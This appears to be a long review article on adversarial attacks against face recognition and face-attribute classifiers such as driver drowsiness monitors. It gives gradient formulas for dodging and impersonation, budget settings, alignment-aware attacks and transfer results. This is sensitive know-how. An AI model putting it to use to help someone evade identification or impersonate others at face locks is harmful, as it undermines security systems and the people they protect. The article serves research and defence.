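# Adversarial attacks on face recognition and face-attribute classifiers, and the risks for surveillance and driver monitoring

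## How face systems reach a decision and where they can be attacked

An adversarial attack on a face system is a deliberate change to a face, or to a picture of one, that makes the software give a wrong answer. The change may be faint pixel noise in an image file, or it may be make-up, printed glasses or light from a projector, and people often notice nothing odd. Some face software identifies the person, as a phone does before it unlocks. Other software estimates a property of the face, such as the person's age or whether the eyes are open, and carmakers use it in cabin cameras that watch for drowsy drivers.

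### From a camera frame to a match

A face recogniser reduces the about two million pixel values in a surveillance camera frame to a single score. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (da Hora, 2026) traces the steps in this process as part of an argument for abolishing the technology. Its account of the engineering holds even if one rejects that argument.

A detector first finds the face and marks five points on it, at the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. Next, the software aligns the face by warping and cropping the picture so that the five points fall in standard places, leaving a square of 112 by 112 pixels. A recogniser that skips alignment makes more errors even when nobody is attacking it. A neural network then turns the aligned square into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that represents the face in every later step.

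Many current systems take that network from *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018), which trained it to identify people. One of the training sets held 5.8 million photos of 85,000 people. To make the task harder, *ArcFace* added a penalty of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) to the angle between a photo's embedding and the centre of that person's cluster. Training therefore packed each person's photos tightly together and pushed different people apart. *ArcFace* then removed the layer that held the identities, and the remaining network produces an embedding for any face, including faces outside the training set. Every embedding has the same fixed length, so only its direction carries information.

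Comparing two faces therefore means measuring the angle between two directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

S(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the two embeddings, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. S is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If S passes the similarity threshold, the system declares the two faces to be the same person. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) used embeddings of 128 numbers and measured squared distance instead. For embeddings of length 1, the two measures are interchangeable because the squared distance equals 2 − 2S. The squared-distance threshold of 1.1 in one of the paper's examples corresponds to a similarity of 0.45.

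Thresholds vary considerably between systems. *City Sentinel* (2026), a design for live surveillance cameras, sets the threshold at 0.35, which accepts any two faces whose embeddings are less than about 70 degrees apart. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a system for finding missing people in crowds, uses ArcFace embeddings too but sets the threshold at 0.72, or about 44 degrees. Commercial products also use different scales. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives scores for two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent algorithm scored the pair at 6803.72 and another at 0.4118, and both scores count as strong matches. An algorithm from 2014 scored the pair at 0.562, which was a failed match. A report that an attack "reached a similarity of 0.5" is therefore hard to interpret without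 knowing the model and its threshold.

The owner of a system sets the threshold by deciding which errors to put up with. Schroff and colleagues define the false-accept rate at a distance threshold d as

FAR(d) = (different-person pairs with distance ≤ d) / (all different-person pairs).

A stricter threshold lowers the false accept rate but makes the system miss more genuine matches. NIST usually calls this the false match rate and reserves "false accept rate" for transactions in which a person may try several times. Measuring a low rate requires many pairs. Drishti's developers chose a threshold of 0.72 using 200 pairs, which are enough to roughly balance misses and false alarms but too few to reveal an error that occurs once in 100,000 comparisons.

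### One-to-one and one-to-many

Verification compares one face with one claimed identity, such as a phone's owner or the person pictured in a passport at an automatic gate. According to Grother, Apple puts the false match rate of Face ID at about 1 in 1,000,000.

Identification compares a face with everyone in a gallery. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which is to compute the similarity between the new embedding and every enrolled one, then rank the gallery by similarity. This takes little memory or time. City Sentinel needs about two kilobytes of memory per enrolled face, and Drishti searches up to 50,000 faces in under two milliseconds. Identification is also harder to get right because, when the person is not in the gallery, the algorithm has to give every enrolled face a low score, as NIST's *Context and Explanation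 of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, part of its continuing test of commercial algorithms, sets each algorithm's threshold to give a false match rate of 0.00001. At that rate, searching a gallery of 50,000 strangers produces an average of one false match every two searches. If the comparisons were independent, about 39% of searches would produce at least one false match. Galleries contain relatives and look-alikes, so real comparisons are not independent and the 39% figure is only a guide. A large watchlist needs a much stricter threshold than a phone to have the same rate of false alarms.

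Grother distinguishes two uses of a face search. In an investigation, the threshold is zero and the software returns a short list, eight candidates in his example, for a human to review. In "lights out" identification, the system reaches the conclusion by itself and needs a threshold above zero. Someone trying to evade an automatic watchlist camera therefore only has to push their score below the threshold. To evade an investigator, they have to drop off the candidate list, which also depends on how well other people in the gallery score.

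### Classifiers that label a face

An attribute classifier takes one face, with no gallery or second image, and returns a label or a number, such as gender, age, or whether the eyes are open. Grother describes the difference between face recognition and attribute classification as "who is in an image" against "what about an image". The two are easy to confuse. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) cites the finding that one gender classifier erred on 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Most press coverage treated this as a result about face recognition, which the study had not tested.

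A driver monitoring system combines several such outputs. According to *Artificial Intelligence Methods in In-Cabin Use Cases* (Rong, Han and colleagues, 2021), a camera in front of the driver usually supplies eyelid movement, gaze direction and head pose, and some systems add yawning, heart rate, steering angle or the car's position in its lane. The most popular measure of drowsiness is the share of time the eyes are closed, which the software calculates over many frames. One of the surveyed systems gets its input from a classifier that sorts eyes into open and closed.

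To detect distraction, the system checks whether the driver is facing and looking at the road. One method first checks for sunglasses and, if it finds them, ignores the eyes and uses head pose alone. This fallback is sensible, but it gives an attacker another target, because someone who could falsely trigger the sunglasses check would remove the gaze signal without having to fool the gaze estimator. A wrong eye label does not by itself mean a missed warning, since how well the extra signals protect the final decision depends on how the maker weighs them.

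### How an attacker computes the change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020) treats finding one as an optimisation problem, where the goal is to find the image x' that is closest to the original x among those that change the model's output and keep every pixel within its valid range.

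The simplest practical recipe is the fast gradient sign method from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014):

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, and θ is the model's internal weights. J is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer moves away from y. The gradient ∇ₓJ contains one slope per pixel value, which is how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. Taking the sign keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. With ε = 8/255, every value moves up or down by 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. The attack resets any value that would leave the scale to the nearest end, 0 or 255 (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019).

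Changing each pixel value by eight steps is hard to see but can be enough to change the system's answer. According to the 2014 paper, this happens because neural networks behave almost linearly over short distances. The loss rises by approximately ε times the sum of the absolute values of all the slopes. An aligned colour crop of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values, so many tiny changes in the right direction add up to a large change in the loss. The effects of random noise of the same strength mostly cancel out. In the paper's tests, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

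*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that to steer the model towards a chosen wrong label t, the attacker replaces y with t and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Either way, the method takes only one step. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the method was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest possible change.

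Projected gradient descent, which goes back to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), takes many smaller steps. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the update as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where xᵗ is the image after t steps (t counts steps here) and α is the size of one step. Π is the projection: after every step it pulls any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the limit. If a pixel began at 120 and the budget is 8 levels, it can wander as the slopes change but always ends between 112 and 128. Attackers usually begin from a random point inside the budget and run the procedure several times. It finds adversarial examples that the single step misses, especially against models with some defensive training, and researchers have made it the standard test of a defence.

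### Aiming the attack at an embedding

A deployed recogniser has no label y to attack, since its makers dropped the naming layer after training. The attacker replaces the loss with a similarity score. Let f(x) be the embedding of the image x, and let e be an enrolled embedding. There are then two goals:

Dodging: x' = x − ε · sign(∇ₓS(f(x), e_self))

Impersonation: x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓS(f(x), e_target))

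A dodger uses the gradient of S to alter the photo so that its similarity to their own enrolled face falls below the threshold. An impersonator uses the gradient to raise the similarity to somebody else's enrolled face. Both can use the iterated version with its projection. If a dodger computes e_self from the same photo they are altering, the similarity starts at its maximum of 1, where the gradient is zero and the formula gives no direction. Using a second photo of the same person solves this, and so does a random start.

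Dodging is usually easier than impersonation. Vakhshiteh and colleagues point out that an attack with no particular target has more room to alter the output, whereas an impersonator must bring it close to one specific point. A higher match threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier. Embeddings of unrelated people tend to lie near a right angle to each other, so an impersonator starts at a similarity of around zero and has to raise it to 0.35 in one system and to 0.72 in another.

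People may have good reasons to evade face recognition. *AuraMask* (2026) describes filters that people can apply to their photos before posting them, to keep face-search software from linking the photos to them. The filters are designed on the assumption that the software will compare one altered photo with one unaltered photo.

### What the attacker knows and can touch

All of these formulas need the gradient, so the attacker needs access to the model's internals. Attacks with that access are called white-box, and those without it are called black-box. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) adds a semi-white-box case, in which the attacker uses the target's internals once to train an image generator, then produces new adversarial faces without them. The survey also uses "obfuscation" where most papers use "dodging".

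Black-box attackers often rely on transfer, which means building the image against a model they own and hoping it also works on the target. In a typical example, *Adv-TGD* (2026) computes its changes on three substitute models and tests them on a fourth that the attack never had access to. Transfer between academic models can be strong. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), images built against ArcFace lost an average of 0.980 in cosine similarity to their originals on CosFace, 0.979 on SphereFace and 0.988 on ElasticFace. An unaltered image has a similarity of 1 to itself, so these images ended up about as far from their originals as a stranger's photo would be. However, the models are closely related. Deng and colleagues write the training rules of ArcFace, CosFace and SphereFace as one formula with different settings. A commercial system with private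 training data is a harder target, and these figures do not show how well the attack would work on one.

A digital attack changes the image file. This is simple for someone who uploads a photo, but at a live camera the attacker must also inject the file in place of the camera's picture. A physical attack changes what stands in front of the lens. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) lists stickers, glasses, make-up and projected light among the methods so far, and notes that many need special equipment or a new computation for each person. An attacker can also plant an image in the gallery. Grother describes a passport applicant who submits a morph, a blend of two faces, so that both people can later match the same document.

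*Phantom* (2026) sorts digital attacks into two families. Noise-based methods spread a faint perturbation over the whole face, while make-up-based methods work it into a plausible cosmetic style taken from a reference photo or a text prompt. Make-up-based methods are semantic attacks, which change something a person can name. The budget ε is a poor measure of how noticeable these attacks are, because dark lipstick may shift a pixel by 100 levels, far outside any budget for noise, and still look normal.

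### Adversarial examples and presentation attacks

In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a fake face, such as a printed photo, a video on a phone or a mask. When a printed photo of the owner unlocks a phone, the recogniser has identified the face correctly, but the check for a live person has failed. An adversarial example targets the recogniser, causing it to compute a misleading embedding from a face that may well be live.

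Presentation attacks and adversarial attacks still overlap. Grother describes spoofing as an effort to maximise the similarity score and evasion as an effort to minimise it, and these descriptions of presentation attacks fit adversarial ones equally well. The surveys also disagree on how to classify physical objects. Kilany and Mahfouz file eyeglasses under spoofing, while Vakhshiteh and colleagues treat adversarial attacks as mainly digital but allow that some are physical. *Adversarial Camouflage* describes the case that is hardest to classify, a mask called AT3D. Its makers adjust the shape of a three-dimensional face model by computation against a recogniser, then print the result for someone to wear. The mask is both a fake face in front of a camera and an adversarial example, and it can get past the recogniser and the software meant to catch fakes.

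## How attacking a face system differs from attacking object recognition

Most of what researchers know about adversarial examples comes from object recognition. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, note that image classifiers were the original target and remain the most popular one. These classifiers choose from a fixed list of labels, such as "cat" or "bus", and are trained on examples of each. A face recogniser has to handle people who were not in its training data, which changes the attacker's task.

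### A score and a threshold instead of a class

*FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) calls a face system closed-set if its training data included everyone it must recognise, and open-set if not. A closed-set system is an ordinary classifier with people as its labels. Phones, passport gates and watchlists are open-set because people enrol after training. Most published attacks on face systems targeted closed-set classifiers, according to *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023), so older results may not apply to open-set systems.

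Suppose an open-set face system declares a match at any similarity of 0.30 or more. Two ordinary photos of the same person score 0.65, so a dodger must lower the score by more than 0.35. A stranger scores 0.05 and must gain 0.25 to impersonate the target. Impersonation is usually harder despite needing the smaller change in score, because the embedding has to move in a specific direction. In 512 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given embedding. Turning the dodger's embedding 63 degrees in a random direction therefore multiplies its similarity to the enrolled one by about 0.45, which takes the score from 0.65 to just below 0.30 and avoids a match. The same random turn lowers the stranger's score from 0.05 to 0.02. The stranger could reach 0.30 with a turn of only 15 degrees, but it would have to be directly towards the target's embedding.

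Raising the threshold makes dodging easier and does not reliably stop impersonation. In *Breaking High Confidence* (2026), a baseline attack on Amazon's face comparison service succeeded at most 0.60% of the time at a confidence threshold of 99. When the researchers used a different network to reconstruct faces, the attack succeeded more than 92.80% of the time at a high-security threshold.

An open-set system can also match one image to two people. A single-label classifier must choose between Alice and Bob, but a face recogniser compares the image with each enrolled person separately. At a match threshold of 0.30, an altered photo of Alice might score 0.32 against Bob and 0.40 against Alice, and match both. If the enrolled embeddings are at right angles to each other, the squares of an image's similarities to them cannot add up to more than 1. One image could therefore match up to 11 unrelated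 people at a threshold of 0.30, but only one at a threshold above about 0.71.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, confirmed that such double matches occur even among unaltered photos. They also found that most black-box attacks that achieved impersonation failed to dodge. If the attacker is enrolled in the system, their own name may therefore still come up, which helps the defender. However, an attacker can pursue both goals at once. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) describes an image that people see as person A but that the software matches to B and not to C.

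Whether open-set systems are easier to attack overall is less clear. Tong and colleagues tested dodging attacks built without any knowledge of the target system, with these success rates:

| Attack | VGGFace, closed-set | VGGFace, open-set | FaceNet, closed-set | FaceNet, open-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | 40% | 26% | 83% | 55% |
| Stickers | 5% | 56% | 1% | 13% |
| Eyeglass frames | 23% | 79% | 13% | 54% |
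| Face mask | 26% | 67% | 30% | 62% |

Tong and colleagues conclude that open-set systems are more vulnerable than closed-set ones. Their results support this for the three wearable patterns, which they tested as digital images, but pixel noise transferred better to the closed-set systems. The open-set and closed-set tests also used different photos and different substitute models, so the decision rule may not explain the whole gap.

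*Adversarial Sticker* (2021) reports the opposite, that matching by similarity usually resists attack better than classification. The papers may disagree because they define success differently. The system in *Adversarial Sticker* returns whichever enrolled person scores highest, so a dodger has to make somebody else the closest match. In *FACESEC*, the dodger's score only has to fall below a threshold. An automatic watchlist camera and an investigator's candidate list differ in the same way, since the camera applies a threshold and the list ranks the closest matches.

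Attacks designed for classifiers do not always work as well on face recognition systems. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) found that the Carlini–Wagner attack, among the strongest against classifiers, behaved unpredictably against face verification at a threshold of 0.448. The attack looks for the smallest change that flips a label, which may not move the embedding very far.

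The threshold also makes attacks harder to measure. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) traced four threshold values that researchers have copied from paper to paper since 2021. These were supposed to give a false-accept rate of 1%, but on whole, unaligned photos they gave 2.3% to 5.4%. A threshold that is too low makes dodging look harder than it is and impersonation look easier. Correcting the threshold reduced the measured success rate of AMT-GAN, an impersonation attack that uses make-up, from 30.2% to 14.1%.

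### What a large gallery changes

An object classifier's list of labels stays the same until someone retrains it, whereas a police force can add people to a watchlist every day. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the standard formula for the effect on false alarms:

P(some false match) = 1 − (1 − FAR)ᴺ

Here N is the number of people in the gallery. For an illustrative false-accept rate of 1 in 100,000 and a gallery of 10,000, a person who is not on the watchlist has a 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, chance of a false match. If 20,000 such people walked past the camera in a day, the system would raise about 1,900 false alerts.

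The formula assumes independence and also that each search makes N separate comparisons. NIST warns that a significant minority of algorithms work differently, and that some hold the false-alarm rate steady as the gallery grows. The chance of a false match also depends on who is enrolled. Suppose false matches occur only between people of the same demographic group, still at a rate of 1 in 100,000, and that the 10,000 enrolled people include 8,000 from one group and 2,000 from another. An innocent person has a 7.7% chance of a false match if they belong to the larger group and a 2.0% chance if they belong to the smaller one.

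Real watchlist systems have far lower error rates than this example. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists a February deployment at Oxford Circus in London, where cameras captured an estimated 41,000 faces and the system compared them with a watchlist of 17,282 people. A false-accept rate of 1 in 100,000 would have produced about 6,500 false alerts, but the police recorded none. BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives the force's overall false-alert rate as 0.0003% of more than three million faces. If the watchlists behind that figure also held about 17,000 people, the system wrongly matched roughly one comparison in five billion.

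The strict threshold that keeps false alerts this rare also makes dodging easier, so in this respect a longer watchlist helps listed people who want to avoid detection. The police record would not reveal such evasion, because it counts true and false alerts but not listed people whom the cameras missed. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that a trial by London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. This could mean that few wanted people passed the cameras or that the system missed them.

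A large gallery helps a different attacker, an intruder trying to enter a building that admits anyone who matches any employee. The intruder can impersonate whichever of thousands of employees they already resemble. NIST has found that larger galleries tend to return higher scores for people who are not in them, because they contain more similar faces.

### One layout for every face

Attacks are easier to reuse across faces than across objects because every aligned face has two eyes, a nose and a mouth in nearly the same places, while a picture of a bus can show it from any side and at any distance. Tong and colleagues, with full access to five closed-set recognisers, computed single patterns that had to work on 20 different faces at once. A single coloured grid on a face mask succeeded at dodging in 56% to 91% of cases, depending on the recogniser. Eyeglass frames succeeded in 2% to 62%,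 so a common layout does not guarantee that a pattern will work on many people. A common layout is not strictly necessary either, since Akhtar and colleagues describe single perturbations that fool object classifiers on almost any image.

Different people's faces also resemble each other more than different classes of object do, such as cats and buses. An impersonator can exploit this by choosing a target of similar age, sex and face shape, and so start from a similarity score of perhaps 0.20 instead of 0.05. Training that pushes different people's embeddings apart counters this, but it works less well for some groups than for others. NIST notes, for example, that some false matches between young males and young females still occur at significant rates.

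### Alignment spoils careless attacks

Unlike object classifiers, which usually just resize a picture, face recognition systems first detect and align the face. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker full access to the recogniser but not to the face detector in front of it. Changing the detector, and with it the crop, cut the attack's success by up to 78%. Changing the formula used to shrink the image made little difference.

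Parlayıcı and colleagues tested how alignment affects an attack. They built dodging images from 1,000 photos with a common gradient attack, using a budget of 16/255, and tested each image on a recogniser that the attack had not used. The attack succeeded for 54.8% of the images when they shrank the whole photo to fit the recogniser, but for 24.4% when they passed the same files through detection and alignment.

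In a separate test on 300 photos, resampling accounted for 26.6 points of a 30.9-point loss, while cropping, which removes any noise in the background, accounted for only 4.7. Alignment resamples the image by calculating new pixels at slightly different positions from those the attacker planned for, which destroys fine noise. Moving the sampling positions by half a pixel of the final image weakened the attack by as much as 55.5 points. A smoother attack that concentrated its changes on the face lost only 6.9 points in the main test, falling from 92.9% to 86.0%.

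An attacker who knows about alignment can include it in the calculation, because the warp is differentiable and the gradient can pass back through it to the original photo. This raised the common attack's success rate from 24.4% to 74.6%, and the attack did almost as well when the system used a different face detector. Alignment therefore protects only against attackers who ignore it. Others benefit from it because so many systems warp faces to the same published template.

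### The attacker is in the picture

In most attacks on a face system, the person in the picture wants the software to make a mistake, whereas a cat misclassified as a dog gains nothing from the error. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) lists motives including unlocking someone else's laptop, avoiding excessive surveillance, and making cameras in distant places report a person who was never there.

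This gives the attacker advantages that someone altering a road sign lacks. They can rehearse in front of their own camera, choose when to approach the real one, hold their head at the angle that worked best, and try again if they fail. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) allows 5, 10 or 30 attempts, to reflect the limits that real log-in systems impose, and estimates the highest chance of success as roughly the number of attempts times the false match rate. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, thirty attempts with ordinary faces would succeed at most about 0.03% of the time. A "master face", whose embedding is close to those of many people at once, can succeed more often.

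Being physically present also limits the attacker, who has to wear the alteration in front of any guard or passer-by and can change their face but not the background behind it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, point out that this makes noise spread over a whole photo impractical. The balance between motive and handicap depends on the setting, with an unattended door favouring the attacker much more than a police van with officers beside it.

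### Several photos of the same person

A gallery may hold several photos of one person, taken from different angles or in different years. A dodger then has to stay below the threshold for all of them, while an impersonator needs to reach it for only one. Extra photos therefore make a watchlist harder to evade but a face lock easier to fool. The owner can raise the threshold to make impersonation harder, but this also makes dodging easier.

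Many experiments leave this out and score dodging against the unaltered version of the same photo. Parlayıcı and colleagues also tested 142 people with one to nine other photos each, recalculating the threshold for each gallery size, and counted an attack as successful only if none of the other photos matched. Alignment still lowered the common attack's success rate by 27.5 points, compared with 37.5 when the reference was the unaltered photo, so the effect does not depend on the simpler test.

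### What counts as the right answer

In object recognition, people decide the correct label by looking at the image. Akhtar and colleagues' general definition of an adversarial example requires that humans would still accept the altered image as showing the original thing. A picture of a cat with faint noise added is still a picture of a cat, so a classifier that labels it "dog" is wrong.

Age and expression lie on a scale. If make-up or editing deepens the lines around someone's eyes, the face may look older, and a model that raises its estimate from 30 to 45 may be describing the picture correctly. Whether the new estimate is a mistake depends on whether the model is meant to estimate apparent age or true age, which make-up doesn't change. A shop that must not sell alcohol to children needs the true age. A smile may be nothing more than what the face shows, and an edit that lifts the corners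 of the mouth far enough changes the correct label from "neutral" to "smiling".

Identity, like true age, is a fact about the person. If a disguise convinces every human viewer that Alice is Bob, the correct answer is still Alice. So agreement among viewers cannot establish whether a recogniser was right, and the researcher Liao has observed that perturbed faces mislead people too. By contrast, the impersonation images in *Breaking High Confidence* look unlike their targets to people, but the software sometimes scored them higher than a pair of real photos of the same person. A sound experiment needs a record of who was photographed, and should compare both the software's and the viewers' answers with it.

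Invented faces have no such record. In *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022) generated faces with an image model, then adjusted their pose, age, gender, smile and glasses to make recognition fail. They limited each adjustment and assumed that, within those limits, the face still belonged to the same person. That assumption is reasonable for a slight turn of the head but harder to defend when age and gender change together, and nobody can check it because the original person never existed.

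### Are faces special?

These differences may not be specific to faces. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* treats face recognition as one case of a wider task, in which software must match things that were absent from its training data and for which it has only one or two examples. It defines its attacks to cover the other cases too. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* puts face recognition in the same category as person re-identification, which tracks someone from one camera to another, often by their body and clothes. Re-identification also relies on similarity scores and stored images, and the people it tracks may want to evade it.

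Some object recognition tasks share the other traits of face systems too. Number plates have one layout, and software can flatten them to a standard rectangle before reading them. Species of small brown birds look at least as alike as people do. Whether a banknote is forged, like a person's identity, depends on facts outside the picture, because a forgery is still a forgery even if no cashier can detect it.

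The objection is right about each trait individually. The useful distinction is between naming a kind of thing and recognising an individual, and face recognition, like re-identification, does the latter. Faces are unusual in combining all the traits and in how uniform the technology is. An attacker who prepares for the standard five-point template has prepared for many recognisers at once, while birds and clothing have no equally common template.

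Attacks from object recognition apply more directly to attribute classifiers than to face recognition, because attribute classifiers choose from a fixed set of labels, such as whether a driver's eyes are open or closed. As in face recognition, though, the inputs are faces that share a layout, and the correct answer is a fact about the person. If an attacker edits the camera feed to replace closed eyes with open ones, the label "open" describes the image accurately, but the driver may still be asleep.

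## Computer experiments on face recognition

The easiest way to test an attack on face recognition is to alter an image file, give it to a recogniser and check whether the score falls above or below the match threshold. Researchers can do this for thousands of photos without a camera or a volunteer, and much of the published evidence on these attacks comes from such tests.

### From pixel noise to a trained generator

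The first attacks on face recognisers used gradient methods from object recognition, which require access to the recogniser's internals. In a query-only attack, the attacker submits an altered photo and uses only the recogniser's answer to choose the next alteration. Dong and colleagues published an example in 2019 that uses an evolutionary search, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. *AdvFaces* (Deb, Zhang and Jain, 2019) reports that this attack needs at least 1,000 queries to produce a realistic face, while most commercial systems allow only a few at a time.

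AdvFaces, their own attack, does the expensive work in advance. Deb and colleagues trained a neural network, the generator, that takes a photo x and returns a mask G(x) of changes to add to it. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

L = L_GAN + 10 · L_identity + L_perturbation

For dodging, L_identity is the similarity between the original photo and the altered one, as measured by FaceNet. For impersonation it is 1 minus the similarity to a photo of the target. L_GAN comes from a second network that learns to tell real photos from altered ones, so the generator can lower this term only by making changes that the second network misses. The last term limits the size of the mask:

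L_perturbation = max(ε, ‖G(x)‖₂)

Here ‖G(x)‖₂ is the overall size of the mask, and ε is a threshold on that size rather than the usual per-pixel limit. The penalty is the same for every mask smaller than ε and grows with size above it. Deb and colleagues set ε to 3 for dodging and 8 for impersonation. Because large masks are penalized, the generator learns to change the parts of the face that move the embedding most, which turned out to be the eyebrows, eyes and nose.

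The training set was CASIA-WebFace, with 494,414 photos of 10,575 people. For testing, the researchers used 9,614 photos of 1,680 people from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of web photos. They set each system's threshold to a false-accept rate of 0.1%, which for ArcFace meant a similarity of 0.28. Dodging succeeded at these rates:

| System | AdvFaces | Projected gradient descent | Fast gradient sign method |
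|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (used to build the attacks) | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.96% |
| SphereFace | 97.2% | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| ArcFace | 64.5% | 33.3% | 35.3% |
| Commercial system A | 83.0% | 18.7% | 32.5% |
| Commercial system B | 60.7% | 1.5% | 18.8% |

The results on the two commercial systems are the most important, because the generator had no access to either. The comparison with projected gradient descent is not entirely fair. That program was written for impersonation, so to test dodging the researchers made it target a random other person, and Zhou and colleagues later found that images that succeed at impersonation often fail to dodge. But the researchers also let the older methods damage the photos far more. On a scale of structural similarity where 1 means two identical images, AdvFaces scored 0.95 and the two older methods scored 0.29 and 0.25. AdvFaces was also faster, taking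 0.01 seconds per image compared with 11.74 for projected gradient descent.

Impersonation worked much less often, with success rates between 20% and 24% on all five systems. That is still about 200 times the rate at which an ordinary stranger's photo would match. Projected gradient descent with access to FaceNet's internals reached 76.8% on FaceNet but only 1.8% on commercial system A, so the trained generator was less effective against the known model but transferred better to other systems.

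How well an attack transfers also depends on how closely the recogniser used to create it is related to the one being attacked. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (Rosberg, Englund and colleagues, 2026) measured this in software that anonymises people by replacing their faces with invented ones. The software uses ArcFace to measure identity, so if an attack makes ArcFace misread the original face, the real person may remain recognisable in the output. Without an attack, six recognisers matched an average of 0.2% of the anonymised faces to the original person, at a false-accept rate of 0.1%. The figure rose to 20.1% when the attacker used ArcFace itself to create the attack, and to 8.5% with CosFace, a closely related model. With FaceNet it was 1.7%, no better than with a network trained on pictures of objects. AdvFaces transferred far better from FaceNet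 to ArcFace, so the type of attack also matters.

### Editing the face instead of the pixels

BoundStyle, one of the newest semantic attacks, can make a person look older or turn their head without editing the pixels directly. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) built it on StyleGAN3 in *STYLEAT*. StyleGAN3 turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic face, and similar codes give similar faces.

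The attack begins by inverting the photo, which means finding the code that makes the generator reproduce it. One network proposes a code and an optimisation refines it. The researchers then tune the generator itself so that it draws this person accurately. From there the attack looks for a change δ to the code that minimises

sim( F(C(G(l + δ))), F(C(x_e)) ), with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ β

where l is the code of the original photo, G the generator, C the cropping and alignment, F the recogniser and x_e the enrolled photo. The radius β limits how far the code may move. The search is 30 steps of projected gradient descent, with codes in place of pixels. Every result is a face that the generator can draw, so the attack cannot give each pixel its own noise.

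Shapira and colleagues tested seven recognisers on 216 pairs of photos from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face, another collection, with the threshold set for a false-accept rate of 1%. Before the attack, the recognisers matched at least 97% of the pairs. Dodging attacks with full access to each recogniser and a radius of 1 succeeded on about 7% of the LFW pairs and 19% of the VGG-Face pairs, averaged over the seven recognisers. At a radius of 3, they succeeded on 54% and 63%.

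The largest edits often made the face look like a different person to human viewers too. In the researchers' survey of 181 people, participants recognised the same person in about 85% of unedited pairs but in only 33.2% of pairs at a radius of 3. At that radius, people did no better than most of the recognisers, so many of the attack's successes may come from edits that changed the person's apparent identity. A radius of 1 gives a fairer test of the software, but the attack is much weaker at that setting.

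BoundStyle's clearer advantage is speed. It took 8.3 seconds per image on one graphics processor, while DiffPrivate, a 2025 attack that edits faces with a diffusion model, took 79.1 seconds. When both had six seconds, one recogniser still matched 98.6% of the faces altered by DiffPrivate and 50.9% of those altered by BoundStyle. The researchers wanted this speed so they could use the attack to train a defence, StyleAT. They separately count about nine processor-days for inverting and tuning their training photos, or roughly 15 seconds for each of 52,269 pairs.

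BoundStyle also transferred better. On LFW, images built against one recogniser were on average 76% as successful against the others, compared with 43% for DiffPrivate.

DiffPrivate was the stronger attack when it had the recogniser's internals and no time limit, with success rates of about 64% on LFW and 84% on VGG-Face at its largest setting. People nevertheless recognised 47% of its most heavily edited faces, more than they did for BoundStyle. Shapira and colleagues think this attack gets part of its strength from faint pixel noise hidden under the visible edits, and they have several pieces of evidence:

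- Filters such as JPEG compression, which remove fine noise but leave the face looking the same, raised recognition of DiffPrivate images by up to 31.5 percentage points. For BoundStyle the gain was at most 6.
- DiffPrivate's changes contained much more fine detail. To capture 90% of their energy, the researchers had to include patterns about twice as fine as for BoundStyle.
- Training a recogniser to resist pixel noise improved its accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 9.3 points and hardly affected its accuracy against BoundStyle.

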